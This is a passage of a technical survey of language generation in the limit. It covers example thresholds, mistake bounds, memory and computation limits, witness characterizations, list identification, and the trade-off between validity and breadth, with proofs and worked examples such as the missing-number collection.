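L3 and L4 each share 100 numbers with L2 but none with L1 or each other. Moving L2 to the end lets the learner reach L3 and L4 before their overlap with L2 interferes, and the learner needs no more examples for L2 than before.

The new algorithm sorts the list incrementally. It adds one language at a time to the end and computes the size of the largest finite intersection of this language with any of the languages before it. If this size is no larger than the score of the language just ahead, the two swap places, and the algorithm repeats this step from the new position. When the language stops moving, the last size computed becomes its score. The learner then intersects languages as before, but in the sorted order. Its threshold for a language is the language's score plus one or the step at which it first considers that language,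 whichever is larger.

By considering many languages early, the learner can make the thresholds Pareto-optimal among the first n languages, for any n chosen beforehand. For some infinite collections, it can't make them Pareto-optimal across all languages at once. In Charikar and Pabbaraju's example, each language is the set of all integers with one number missing. A list of thresholds for this collection is achievable exactly when, for every t, infinitely many of the thresholds are at least t. Lowering a single threshold to 1 never breaks this condition, so a learner can improve on any achievable list.

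### A gap that Lean exposed

Li and Zhang found an error in the proof of the new thresholds while formalizing it for GenLimitLib. The sorting procedure stores each score with the group of languages whose intersection has that size. The original proof included the claim that this group remains a largest one as the procedure inserts more languages.

Two disjoint languages, A and B, refute the claim. When the procedure inserts A, it finds no finite intersection, so it stores an empty group and a score of 0. When it inserts B, the intersection of A and B has size 0, which is no larger than A's score, so B moves ahead of A. The group {A, B} now has a finite intersection and includes A, but the group stored for A is still empty.

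The error is in the bookkeeping, and the repair is short. Li and Zhang show that no finite intersection of A with languages ahead of it is ever larger than A's score, which is all the threshold argument needs. The algorithm and thresholds stay the same, and Lean has checked the repaired proof.

GenLimitLib covers 405 claims in about 124,000 lines of code, with full Lean proofs for 217 and partial proofs for another 82. Li and Zhang list 14 claims as inconsistent or contradicted in their current wording, and five more as having a gap in the proof or an underspecified statement. These problems are a good reason to check proofs in this two-year-old literature by computer.

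### How large the bounds can be

A finite bound on the number of examples may still be too large to be useful in practice. Suppose L1 contains the strings over the 26 letters in which each of A to M appears at most once and each of N to Z at least once, and L2 swaps the two conditions. Both languages are infinite and have short descriptions. The strings in both languages are those that contain every letter exactly once, and there are 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, of them. An adversary can show all of these strings before the learner can tell the languages apart.

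This is a variant of an example by Arenas and colleagues, who asked how the required number of examples grows with the size of the descriptions. If the candidates are N regular languages over an alphabet of a letters, each recognized by an automaton with at most s states, then a^(s^N) examples suffice. Any intersection of the candidates has an automaton with at most s^N states, so if the intersection is finite, all its strings are shorter than s^N. The bound is doubly exponential in N, and Arenas and colleagues construct collections for which this kind of growth is unavoidable.

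No algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples from two context-free grammars. The proof turns a computer program into a pair of grammars. Each string that both grammars can produce is a complete step-by-step record of the program's run. One grammar checks the transitions from odd to even steps and the other checks those from even to odd steps, so only a correct record satisfies both. Either of two separator symbols can follow each step in the record, so a program that halts after t steps gives exactly 2^t common strings.

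Suppose an algorithm could compute a sufficient number m for any such pair. If the program halts after t steps, m must be larger than 2^t. We could therefore run the program for log2 m steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. A sufficient number exists for every pair of grammars, but as the grammars get longer, it grows faster than any computable function.

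### Counting mistakes instead of examples

A learner can make its last mistake late and still make few mistakes. In the 26-letter example, it can output strings that contain every letter once until they run out. It has to guess only after that, and a wrong guess counts as one mistake. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) generalized this in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, showing that for a collection of N languages, a learner can limit itself to log2 N mistakes, rounded down, provided the adversary doesn't repeat examples.

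Every candidate language starts with weight 1. At each step, the learner outputs the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the largest total weight. When the next example arrives, the learner discards the candidates that don't contain it. It then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that doesn't contain the learner's last output.

Let x be the learner's output and y the next example. Doubling adds the weight of the candidates that contain y but not x. Discarding removes at least the weight of those that contain x but not y. The learner chose x when it could have chosen y, so it removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total weight never exceeds N. K is never discarded, and its weight doubles with every mistake, reaching 2^M after M mistakes. Therefore 2^M ≤ N.

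This learner also makes no mistakes after m* + 1 examples, just like the earlier learner. If the closure contains a new string, every surviving candidate contains it, so it has the largest possible weight and the learner outputs a string with that weight. No learner can improve the mistake bound in general, because for every N there is a collection of N languages in which the adversary can force log2 N mistakes by ruling out half the candidates at a time.

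For an infinite list, the same method with smaller starting weights for later languages makes at most 3 log2 i + log2(π²/6) mistakes when the target is L_i. If the target is the millionth language on the list, that is at most 60 mistakes. With an infinite list, however, the learner may have to choose between making few mistakes and making its last mistake early.

Li and Zhang worked out this trade-off exactly for one family. Let C1, C2, C3, … be disjoint finite blocks of strings. The language L_i consists of the blocks C1 to C_i and an infinite set R_i of strings that are in no other language. Suppose the adversary has shown exactly the blocks C1 to C_k. The learner can output a string from R_k, which is valid only if K is L_k, or one from C_{k+1}, which is valid if K is any later language.

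If the learner always chooses R_k, it can make i − 1 mistakes on L_i, one at the end of each earlier block. If it always chooses the next block, it makes at most one mistake on L_i, but that mistake can come after the adversary has shown all of C_i, which may be very large. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold used a similar family to show that any learner with thresholds close to Charikar and Pabbaraju's original ones must sometimes make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to i.

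### Limits on computation

These bounds allow the learner unlimited time to choose each output. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, show how much this can matter, using a random function H that anyone can query, a standard idealization in cryptography. For each secret key b of λ bits, the language L_b contains one string for every index i, consisting of λ, i and the λ-bit value H(b, i). The learner knows λ but not b. To output a new valid string, it must give the correct value of H(b, i) for an index i that the adversary has not yet shown.

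A learner with unlimited queries never makes a mistake. It can go through all 2^λ keys, keep those that fit the examples, and search for a new index at which they all give the same value. With probability one, infinitely many such indices exist. But a learner whose number of queries per output is polynomial in λ and in the number of outputs so far has almost no chance of finding the key, and its outputs are little better than blind guesses. For every such learner there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all large enough λ, the learner makes more than 2^(cλ) mistakes on average for some target.

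The closure dimension of this collection is 0, the lowest possible value, so a shortage of examples does not cause the difficulty. No one yet knows whether the same gap exists without the random function, or for more natural languages.

### Randomly drawn examples

So far the adversary could choose the worst order. Suppose instead that each example is drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution that gives every string of K a positive probability. If the learner has a threshold T for K that doesn't depend on the order, its chance of an invalid output falls exponentially with the number of draws. To see why, pick any T strings of K and let p be the probability of the least likely one. After n draws, each of these strings is still missing with probability at most (1 − p)^n, so the chance of an invalid output is at most T(1 − p)^n.

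The rate can be slow, since p may be tiny and T huge, but in general no learner can do better than exponential. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves this for a version of the problem in which some examples may lie outside every candidate. In the simplest case, there are two disjoint languages and a string s that belongs to neither. Half of all examples are s, and the rest come from one of the two languages. The first n examples are all s with probability 2^(−n), and in that case the learner has no information about which language to use.

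In practice, one would also like a bound that holds for every target and a limit on computing time. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, study a model that offers both but makes stronger assumptions. The languages are finite sets of n-bit strings, and every string of K is equally likely to be the next example. The learner must produce a sampler whose outputs are almost uniformly distributed over K, so it must cover nearly all of K and avoid invalid strings. The learner may fail with a small probability.

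If computing time doesn't matter, the number of examples it needs grows with the collection's VC dimension, a standard measure of how many strings the candidates can divide into valid and invalid in every possible way. For efficient learning, Kalavasis and colleagues give a method that combines three tools:

- a procedure that finds a candidate consistent with a set of labelled examples;
- a procedure that samples from intersections of candidates and estimates their size;
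- a learner that works from statistical estimates instead of individual examples.

Being able to sample from single candidates would not be enough in general. Under a cryptographic assumption, there is a collection for which a learner with this ability and the other two tools still could not learn to sample from K in polynomial time. As in Charikar and Pabbaraju's algorithm, the hard part is working with intersections of candidates.

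### Limits on memory

All these learners keep every example they have seen. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a generator with no memory can succeed for every countable collection, using only the current example and without knowing how many steps have passed.

This requires two changes to the game. The adversary may repeat each example only finitely many times, because otherwise it could return forever to an example that leads the learner to make a mistake. The learner outputs an infinite set of strings, which must eventually lie inside K, instead of a single new string. It has no record of which strings have already appeared, so it could not reliably output a new one.

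Suppose the strings of the universe are numbered and the target language is L_z. When the learner sees string number x, it intersects the languages among L_1 to L_n that contain this string, using the largest n ≤ x for which the intersection is infinite. The output lies inside L_z whenever n is at least z. If n is smaller than z, either x is smaller than z, or the string belongs to an intersection of some of the first z languages that contains only finitely many strings. There are only finitely many such intersections, so only finitely many strings can lead to an invalid output. The adversary can show each of them only finitely often, and after that every output is valid.

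When the missing-number collection is listed with the full set first, the learner responds to the number x with the set of all numbers from x upwards. If 8 is missing, the sets for examples 1 to 7 wrongly include 8, while the set for every example from 9 on is valid. If the adversary could show 3 infinitely often, the learner would repeat the same mistake forever.

Covering a large part of K is harder without memory. For a collection of five languages, a memoryless learner can guarantee that its output set contains at least a sixth of K infinitely often, and for some collections no memoryless learner can do better. Remembering the most recent examples, however many, does not improve this guarantee, because the adversary can fill the learner's memory with uninformative ones. If the learner can instead choose which examples to remember, the guaranteed share rises to a third of K with one example,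 half with two, and all of K with three.

Limited memory hinders identification more than generation. A learner with full memory can identify every finite collection, but Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues show that a learner that remembers only its last guess can fail on a collection of three languages. Let T be an infinite set and a, b and c three strings outside it, and let the candidates be T with a and b, T with a and c, and T with b and c. To identify K, the learner has to keep track of which of the three extra strings it has seen, but it can store this information only in its last guess, which has just three possible values. If the final guess may differ from K in finitely many strings, remembering only the last guess is enough for every finite collection.

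*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures memory in bits. The candidates are the languages that automata with at most s states can recognize over an alphabet of k letters. The learner has to settle on a language inside K that omits as few of K's strings as possible. With memory exponential in s, it can identify K exactly. With memory polynomial in s, it can find a language that omits at most on the order of k^(2s−2) strings, all shorter than 2s − 1 letters. Reducing the omissions to k^((1−ε)s), with ε between 0 and 1, already requires memory exponential in εs.

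## Which collections can be identified, which only generated from, and which neither?

A collection of infinite languages can be in one of three positions.

| Position | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A learner can identify it and generate from it | All sets that lack exactly one positive integer | The smallest number not yet seen is eventually the missing one |
| A learner can generate from it but not identify it | The missing-number collection, which adds the full set | Numbers above the largest example are eventually safe, but the adversary can keep withholding one number after another |
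| A learner can do neither | All infinite sets of positive integers | The adversary can make every output wrong |

Every collection that can be identified can also be generated from, because a learner that identifies K can output new strings from its current guess. Mansouri and colleagues point out that it can even settle on one infinite set of outputs, the guessed language itself. An identifiable collection must also be countable, because there are only countably many finite sequences of examples, so a learner can guess only countably many languages.

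Some natural collections can be generated from but not identified. One example is the collection of languages defined by patterns of variables, such as xyx. A pattern's language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a string, which may be empty. Over a two-letter alphabet, no learner can identify this collection, but Mansouri and colleagues show that one nonempty example is enough to generate from it. If the learner sees abba, it can repeat every letter the same number of times and output aabbbbaa, then aaabbbbbbaaa, and so on. These strings fit any pattern that abba fits, because repeating the letters within each variable's replacement produces them.

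### Collections that defeat every generator

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can generate in the limit from any countable collection. A collection that no learner can generate from must therefore be uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, contains all its languages. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that no learner can generate from the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers.

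The adversary first shows 1. After each output, it shows one more than the largest example or output so far. K is the set of all the numbers it shows, which is infinite and therefore in the collection. Every example shown after an output is larger than that output, so each output is either a number the learner has already seen or not in K, and is wrong in both cases.

The adversary can still fix K before the game, as the rules require, because it can predict every output. If the learner always outputs one more than the largest example, the examples are 1, 3, 5, 7, … and K is the set of odd numbers. If the learner first outputs 2 and then always outputs the largest example plus the gap between the two largest, the examples are 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, … and K is the set of triangular numbers.

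Randomness does not help the learner. In Hanneke and colleagues' proof, the adversary chooses its n-th example so large that the probability of any earlier output reaching it is at most 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many outputs are valid.

An uncountable collection can be easy to generate from. For example, uncountably many sets contain all the even numbers, and a learner can generate from any of them by outputting new even numbers. Other collections defeat every learner even though all their languages are dense. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, consider the collection of all sets of density one, meaning that the share of the first n numbers missing from the set tends to zero. At stage r, the adversary shows every number up to 2^r that it has not yet shown or banned. If the learner's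 next output is a number it has not seen, the adversary bans that number forever. Each stage adds at most one banned number, and that number is above 2^r, so at most log2 n numbers below n are ever banned. The target language K, the set of numbers never banned, therefore has density one, but the learner makes an error at the end of every stage because its output is either banned or already seen.

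### Two generators that cannot be combined

Li, Raman and Tewari extended the theory to uncountable collections in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024). They proved that a learner can generate from the union of two uniformly generatable collections, and asked whether this holds for any two generatable collections. For identification, the answer was already no, since the missing-number collection can't be identified even though it is the union of two identifiable collections, the "all but n" sets and the full set alone.

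Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, showed that generation can fail in the same way. They use two collections of sets of integers:

- C1 consists of all sets that contain every integer from some point upwards.
- C2 consists of all sets that contain every negative integer.

The sets may also contain any other integers. A learner can generate from C1 by outputting 0, 1, 2, … and from C2 by outputting −1, −2, −3, …, using the examples only to skip numbers it has already seen.

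Suppose a learner could generate from the union of C1 and C2. The adversary begins by listing 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it continued forever, K would be the set of all nonnegative integers, which is in C1, so the learner must at some point output a number above the largest example so far. Say it outputs 5 after seeing 0, 1 and 2.

The adversary then shows −1 and continues with 6, 7, 8, …, never showing 3, 4 or 5. If it went on like this, K would consist of −1, 0, 1, 2 and every integer from 6 up. This set is also in C1, and −1 is its only negative member, so the learner must again output a number above the largest example. Suppose it outputs 12 after seeing 8. The adversary then shows −2 and continues with 13, 14, 15, …, never showing 9, 10, 11 or 12.

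Each stage ends after finitely many steps and adds one more negative integer. Over infinitely many stages, the adversary shows all the negative integers, so K is in C2. But K lacks the outputs that ended the stages, including 5 and 12, so the learner has made infinitely many errors. It could have avoided them by outputting only negative integers, but the adversary would have stayed in one stage forever, and K would have only finitely many negative members.

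A single learner can generate from a similar pair of collections, one consisting of all the sets that contain every negative integer and the other of all the sets that contain every positive integer. The learner that Hanneke and colleagues describe measures the unbroken runs of examples down from −1 and up from 1, and generates on the side with the longer run. Unless K contains both sides entirely, the run on the incomplete side eventually stops growing, and the other side is safe. This learner fails for C1 and C2 because a set in C1 may lack a few small positive integers. Both runs can then stop, and their lengths don't determine which side is safe.

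In the proof above, the adversary needs only those members of C1 that consist of finitely many integers and everything from some point up. There are only countably many of these. Hanneke and colleagues, who independently proved that unions can fail, give a pair in which one collection is countable and the other is uniformly generatable. Neither could be any simpler in this respect. If both were countable, so would their union be, and if both were uniformly generatable, Li, Raman and Tewari's result would apply. (The second of these facts depends on the discrete universe. In *On Generation in Metric Spaces* (2026), where the examples are points and a new output must keep its distance from them, even two uniformly generatable collections can have a union that defeats every generator.)

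There is therefore no general way to merge two successful generators into one that succeeds wherever either of them does. In classification, by contrast, finite unions of learnable classes remain learnable, and boosting combines weak classifiers into strong ones. If a learner runs both generators, then from some point on at least one of the two outputs is valid at every step, but the learner has to choose one and never finds out which of its past choices were wrong. For countable collections, the learner can merge the two lists of candidates and generate from the combined list, but this requires the lists, not just the generators. Bai and colleagues show that the problem disappears, even for countably many collections, if the learner may ask at every step whether a string of its choice belongs to K.

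### Finite witnesses

Li, Raman and Tewari also left open which collections, countable or not, allow generation in the limit. Li and colleagues answered this in September 2026. In their answer, each language L in the collection gets a finite set T(L) of its own strings, called its witness. L is *active* at a given sample if L contains the sample and the sample contains T(L). A learner can generate from the collection exactly when the witnesses can be chosen so that, at every finite sample, either no language is active or the active languages share infinitely many strings.

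Unlike the closure, the intersection of the active languages does not depend on consistent languages whose witnesses have not yet appeared. The requirement on witnesses is also easier to meet than the one on Angluin's tell-tales, because witnesses only have to ensure that the active languages overlap enough, not rule out smaller languages.

If suitable witnesses exist, the learner outputs a new string that all active languages share. Because K's witness is finite, it eventually appears in full. From then on K is always active, so every output is valid.

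The converse is harder because a successful generator may use the order of the examples, so sorting them first can make it fail. Suppose K is the set of positive integers, and a generator outputs 0, which is not in K, while the examples are in increasing order with a gap, and otherwise outputs one more than the largest example. In an enumeration of K, the missing number must eventually arrive out of order, which ends the errors. If the examples are sorted first, the errors can keep recurring because the sorted sample can have a gap again each time new examples arrive. Li and colleagues instead build a new generator g that simulates the old one on many possible orderings of the sample. Its output depends only on which examples have appeared, and every language L has a finite witness T(L) such that g is correct on any finite sample that contains T(L) and lies inside L.

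Suppose the languages active at some sample had only a finite set C of strings in common. C contains the sample, and therefore the witnesses of all these languages, and it is a subset of each language. So if g receives C as its sample, it must output a new string that belongs to all of them. But every string they share is already in C. The active languages must therefore share infinitely many strings.

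In the missing-number collection, the full set can have an empty witness and "all but n" can have the witness {n + 1}. A finite sample then activates only finitely many languages, and their intersection lacks only finitely many numbers. The same idea gives a short new proof that every countable collection allows generation. For each L_i, choose a single string as the witness. It must differ from the witnesses of all earlier languages and lie outside every intersection of languages among L_1 to L_i that is a finite set. Only finitely many languages can be active at once. If L_i is the last of them, the intersection of the active languages contains the witness of L_i, so that intersection must be infinite.

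Witnesses that work for C1 and C2 separately can fail for their union. C2 needs only empty witnesses, because all its languages share the negative integers. In C1, a set that contains everything from i up can have the witness {i}. But at the sample {5}, both the set of all integers from 5 up and the set consisting of 5 and the negative integers are active, and they share only 5. No other choice of witnesses would work either, since no learner can generate from the union.

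Li and colleagues also define a collection's *separation width* as the smallest number d for which witnesses of at most d strings suffice. The width is ω if finite witnesses suffice but their sizes have no common bound, and ω + 1 if finite witnesses do not suffice.

| Collection | Separation width |
|---|---|
| All sets that contain every even number | 0 |
| The missing-number collection | 1 |
| All sets that contain every negative integer or every positive integer | ω |
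| The union of C1 and C2 | ω + 1 |
| All infinite sets of positive integers | ω + 1 |

Countable collections have width at most 1, but uncountable collections can have any finite width. Lean has checked both the characterization and these widths.

A small width does not mean fast learning, since the adversary can delay even a single witness string for arbitrarily long. The theorem also gives no method for finding witnesses or computing the width from a description of the collection. How a collection behaves on finite samples does not determine whether a learner can generate from it. The sets that lack only finitely many positive integers form a countable collection, so a learner can generate from it, while no learner can generate from the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers. But in both collections, the closure of any finite sample is the sample itself, and any finite set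 of numbers can be divided into valid and invalid ones in every possible way.

The width also does not determine whether a program can generate from a collection. Li and colleagues construct a language of density one with no infinite subset that a program can list. The collection containing only this language has width 0, but no program can generate from it without membership queries.

Mansouri and colleagues found a similar condition for learners that must settle on one infinite set of valid outputs. Languages with the same witness must all have infinitely many strings in common, and two languages that each contain the other's witness must have the same witness. The missing-number collection, for which no learner can always settle, fails this condition. All but finitely many of its languages would need the same witness as the full set, but those languages have only finitely many numbers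 in common.

### Identification with several guesses

Identification becomes easier if the learner may name several candidates at each step. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) allows k guesses per step and requires that, from some step on, at least one guess is correct at every step. Two guesses are enough for the missing-number collection. The learner always guesses the full set and "all but n", where n is the smallest number it has not seen.

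If K may lack up to two numbers, two guesses are no longer enough. The adversary enumerates the full set until the learner names it, then withholds some number i until the learner names "all but i". If the learner no longer guesses the full set, the adversary returns to it. If the learner still guesses the full set, the adversary also withholds a second number j until the learner names "all but i and j". The learner has now dropped either the full set or "all but i", and the adversary returns to the one it dropped. Each time the adversary resumes a language, it first shows the smallest member it has not yet shown. It therefore completely enumerates either the full set or one particular "all but i", and the learner leaves that language out infinitely often.

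If K may lack up to k numbers, the learner needs exactly k + 1 guesses. If K may lack any finite number of them, no fixed number of guesses is enough, although the collection is countable and a learner can generate from it.

Charikar and colleagues prove that k guesses suffice exactly when the collection is a union of k collections, each identifiable with one guess. If the collection is such a union, the learner can run the k identifiers at once. For the converse, they use nested tell-tales. A language's tell-tale may lie inside a smaller candidate only if that candidate meets the same condition for k − 1 guesses. Sorting the languages by level then splits the collection into k identifiable parts. For example, the missing-number collection splits into the full set and the "all but n" sets.

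In ordinary classification, extra guesses add no such power, because the learner can test its k candidates on fresh labelled data and keep the best. Here, fresh examples can never refute a candidate that is too large, even when they are drawn at random from K. If k guesses are not enough against the adversary, then for any learner with k guesses there is a target K and a probability distribution for which the chance that the guesses omit K does not tend to zero.

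## Can a generator cover the whole language and stay valid?

A generator can easily achieve either validity or full coverage if it doesn't need both. *On the Limits of Language Generation* gives the example of a language model that only outputs "I am a language model", which never produces a false statement but leaves out every other true one. A generator that may output any string in the universe covers all of K, but also everything outside it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can start with broad coverage and many errors, then become valid but cover little of K. They asked whether every generator that becomes valid has to lose breadth in this way.

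Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas answered this question in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, as did Charikar and Pabbaraju independently. For most collections of interest, no generator can become valid and still cover all of K, or even all but finitely many of its strings. (Covering a fixed share of K is easier, and the next section deals with it.)

### Four definitions of breadth

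A single output string doesn't show a generator's breadth, so the definitions below use its *output set* G_t, which contains every string it could produce if the examples stopped at step t and it kept generating. For a randomized generator, this includes every string with positive probability. For every target K and every enumeration, each definition must hold from some step on.

*Exact breadth* means that G_t consists of precisely those strings of K that are not yet in the sample:

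G_t = K \ S_t.

It doesn't matter whether the output set may contain the examples, because a generator can always add or remove them.

No learner achieves exact breadth for the missing-number collection. If one did, its output could be used to identify K, which no learner can do for this collection, however much it computes. At step t, an identifier would look for the smallest number up to t that is in neither G_t nor the sample. If it found such a number n, it would guess "all but n", and otherwise the full set. Once G_t had exact breadth, the identifier could find only the number missing from K, if there is one, so its guesses would eventually be right.

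*Approximate breadth* means that G_t lies inside K and misses only finitely many of K's strings. For the missing-number collection, the learner can choose G_t to be the set of all numbers above the largest example. If K is "all but 8" and the examples are 3, 7, 2 and 12, then G_t is 13, 14, 15, …. All its members are valid, and the only unseen members of K it misses are 1, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 11.

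*Unambiguous generation* allows both errors and omissions, as long as G_t is closer to K than to any other candidate. The distance between two sets is the number of strings that belong to exactly one of them. If K is the even numbers and the only other candidate is the odd numbers, G_t can be the even numbers with 2, 4 and 6 removed and 1 added. Its distance from K is 4, and its distance from the odd numbers is infinite.

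This leniency does not help with the missing-number collection, because its candidates are too close together. The full set and "all but n" differ only in n, so G_t is closer to the full set if it contains n and closer to "all but n" if it does not. If K is the full set, G_t must therefore contain every number. If K is "all but n", G_t must lack n, and it must contain every other number m, because otherwise it would be equally close to "all but m". So unambiguous generation requires G_t to equal K here, which no learner can achieve.

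In *exhaustive generation*, which Charikar and Pabbaraju introduced, the generator has a plan at each step for everything it would output if the examples stopped, and it outputs the first string in that plan. From some step on, the plan may contain only finitely many invalid strings, and the plan, the earlier outputs and the sample must together include every string in K.

A generator can achieve this for the missing-number collection without looking at the examples. It outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If 8 is missing, its only error is at step 8. All its later outputs are valid, and together with the first seven they cover K. This works because the definition does not require outputs to be new.

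### Turning a generator into an identifier

*On the Limits of Language Generation* extends the missing-number argument to every collection that a learner cannot identify. If a generator had exact breadth for such a collection, it could be used to build an identifier for that collection, which cannot exist.

The useful information for the identifier is which strings the generator can never output. If the generator has exact breadth, the identifier can work out which strings are outside K, because they are the ones in neither the output set nor the sample. The outputs alone would not help, because they are only more valid strings. Angluin showed in 1988 that even examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution do not make an unidentifiable collection identifiable.

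At step t, the identifier does the following:

1. It runs the generator on the sample to obtain G_t.
2. It labels each of the strings u1, …, u_t valid if the string is in G_t or in the sample, and invalid otherwise.
3. It guesses the first language among L1, …, L_t that agrees with all these labels, or any language if none does.

Once the generator has exact breadth, every label is correct. Let L_z be the first copy of K on the list. Each earlier language differs from K on at least one string, and the label of that string rules the language out. Once t is large enough, these labels have ruled out all the earlier languages, and the identifier always guesses L_z. The labels can rule out languages that are too large, which valid examples never do. If K is "all but 8", the label of 8 rules out the full set.

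To carry out the second instruction, an identifier that is a computer program must also be able to decide, from a description of the generator and a string, whether the generator could ever output that string. For some generators, no program can do this. For example, a generator could pick a computer program and a number of steps at random, output the program if it halts within that many steps, and otherwise try again. Its possible outputs are exactly the programs that halt, so deciding whether a string is among them would solve the halting problem.

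Language models avoid this difficulty because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To check a given string, the identifier computes the probability of each token given the ones before it, then the probability of stopping. The model can output the string exactly when all these probabilities are positive. This also works if the model calls other programs, such as a code interpreter, or makes random choices while computing a token. As long as the model always finishes each token, it can use only a limited number of random bits, and the identifier can try all their values. The impossibility result therefore applies to any generator that writes token by token and always finishes each token, whatever its architecture.

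The impossibility also holds when examples are drawn at random, where a generator succeeds if its probability of lacking exact breadth tends to zero as the number of examples grows. The proof has to rule out an identifier that makes errors forever but with a vanishing probability at each step. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas first show that, for an unidentifiable collection, any identifier has some target and distribution for which it guesses wrongly infinitely often with probability at least 1/3. If an identifier's error probability tended to zero for every target and distribution, one could split the examples into batches, run the identifier on each batch and take a vote. The vote's error probabilities would fall fast enough to have a finite sum, so with probability one it would make only finitely many errors, contradicting the first result.

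### Which collections allow which kind of breadth

Charikar and Pabbaraju proved impossibility results for particular collections without assuming anything about how the generator computes its outputs. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas then proved a result that covers every countable collection, also without such assumptions. They showed that a learner can generate with exact breadth if and only if each candidate language has a tell-tale, which is Angluin's condition for identification.

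Their proof uses an adversary directly. Suppose some language L* has no tell-tale, so every finite set of its strings is contained in a candidate that is a proper subset of L*. The adversary shows the generator one string of L*, picks a smaller candidate that contains it, and enumerates that candidate until the generator's output set has exact breadth for it. If this never happens, the generator has failed on the smaller candidate.

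If this happens, the output set lacks exact breadth for L*. The adversary then shows the strings of L* that it skipped, along with at least one outside the smaller candidate. It picks a new smaller candidate that contains everything shown so far and starts another round. Over infinitely many rounds, the adversary enumerates all of L*, and the generator lacks exact breadth for L* at the end of every round's enumeration phase.

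The argument relies only on the fact that no output set can have exact breadth for two different candidates at once. The same is true of unambiguous generation, so it also requires Angluin's condition. So does any training method that guarantees a strictly lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) for K than for every other candidate.

An output set can have approximate breadth for two different languages. For example, the set 13, 14, 15, … has approximate breadth for both the full set and "all but 8". This is possible only if the two languages differ in finitely many strings, so to defeat the generator, the adversary needs smaller candidates that lack infinitely many strings of L*.

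The *weak Angluin condition* rules out such candidates. It requires each language L in the collection to have a finite subset T such that, if a candidate contains T and is a proper subset of L, it omits only finitely many strings of L. This condition is necessary and sufficient for each of two goals, approximate breadth and exhaustive generation.

The missing-number collection satisfies the weak condition even when the sets T are empty, because any two of its candidates differ in at most two numbers. The regular languages do not satisfy the condition. Neither does a simpler collection used by Charikar and Pabbaraju, which consists of the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards.

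For this second collection, the adversary uses much the same rounds as against identifiers of arithmetic progressions, adding one more negative number each time. It ends a round once the generator's plan contains only finitely many negative numbers. The generator must eventually produce such a plan, because K may have no members below those already shown. In the end K is the set of all integers, but at the end of each round the plan, the earlier outputs and the sample together contain only finitely many negative numbers, so they miss infinitely many members of K. Randomness does not help, even if the generator only has to meet the two requirements with probability above one half at each step.

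When the weak condition holds, a small change to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is enough. The learner outputs all the unseen strings of the critical language it has picked, rather than just one. Eventually the picked language is K or a subset of K, and the sample contains the finite set T that the condition provides for K. The picked language contains the sample and therefore T, so by the weak condition it can lack only finitely many strings of K.

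If the collection satisfies Angluin's full condition, the picked language cannot be a proper subset of K, and the same algorithm achieves exact breadth. If the collection satisfies neither condition, the output set is still an infinite subset of K. The learner does not need to be told which case applies, but it must be able to check whether one candidate language is a subset of another.

When the missing-number collection is listed with the full set first, this generator eventually misses at most one unseen number. It does much better than the generator that uses only numbers above the largest example, but it is still not guaranteed to include that one remaining number.

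A learner with only membership queries can achieve approximate breadth if it also has a procedure that lists the sets T. The learner follows Angluin's method for identification, which under the weak condition may settle on a language with finitely many extra strings. At step t, the learner leaves the first t strings of the universe, u1 to u_t, out of its output set, which eventually removes all the extra strings.

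### When the output set has to settle

The generators with approximate breadth described so far may keep changing their output sets forever. In practice, training ends and leaves a fixed model. A generator is *stable* if its output set eventually stops changing. (For this purpose, the output set may include examples.)

Stability makes approximate breadth as hard as exact breadth. Suppose a generator settles on a subset G of K that misses only finitely many of K's strings. The adversary must eventually show each missed string. Adding the sample to G then gives all of K, so the generator could achieve exact breadth. This fails if the output set keeps changing, because the generator may miss new strings as the old ones appear. For example, if the generator's output set is all numbers above the largest example so far, the adversary can always withhold some smaller number.

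The table shows which condition a countable collection must satisfy for each goal.

| Goal for the output set | Output set may keep changing | Output set must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact breadth | Angluin's condition | Angluin's condition |
| Unambiguous generation | Angluin's condition | Angluin's condition |
| Approximate breadth | Weak condition | Angluin's condition |
| All of K and at most finitely many invalid strings | Weak condition | Weak condition |
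| An infinite part of K and no invalid strings | None | An extra condition, which the missing-number collection fails |
| All of K and any number of invalid strings | None | None |

If the output set may contain a few invalid strings, stability requires no further concessions. For the missing-number collection, a generator can use the set of all positive integers from the start and never change it. This set contains every valid number and at most one invalid one.

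*On Characterizations for Language Generation* lists Angluin's condition as necessary for stable exhaustive generation. That is correct for Charikar and Pabbaraju's first definition, which allowed no invalid strings in the plan. Their revised definition allows finitely many, and the weak condition is enough for it. With the missing-number collection, for example, a generator whose plan is always 1, 2, 3, … meets the revised definition without ever changing its output set.

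A collection can allow stable generation of infinitely many valid strings without allowing approximate breadth. One example is the collection containing the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. After seeing one example x, a learner can settle on all the integers above x. These are valid for every possible K, but if K is the set of all integers, the learner misses infinitely many strings. It can do better by using all integers from the smallest example upwards. This set is always valid and never shrinks, but it never covers all the integers. By contrast, the missing-number collection allows approximate breadth but no stable infinite set of valid outputs.

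### Possible errors and frequent errors

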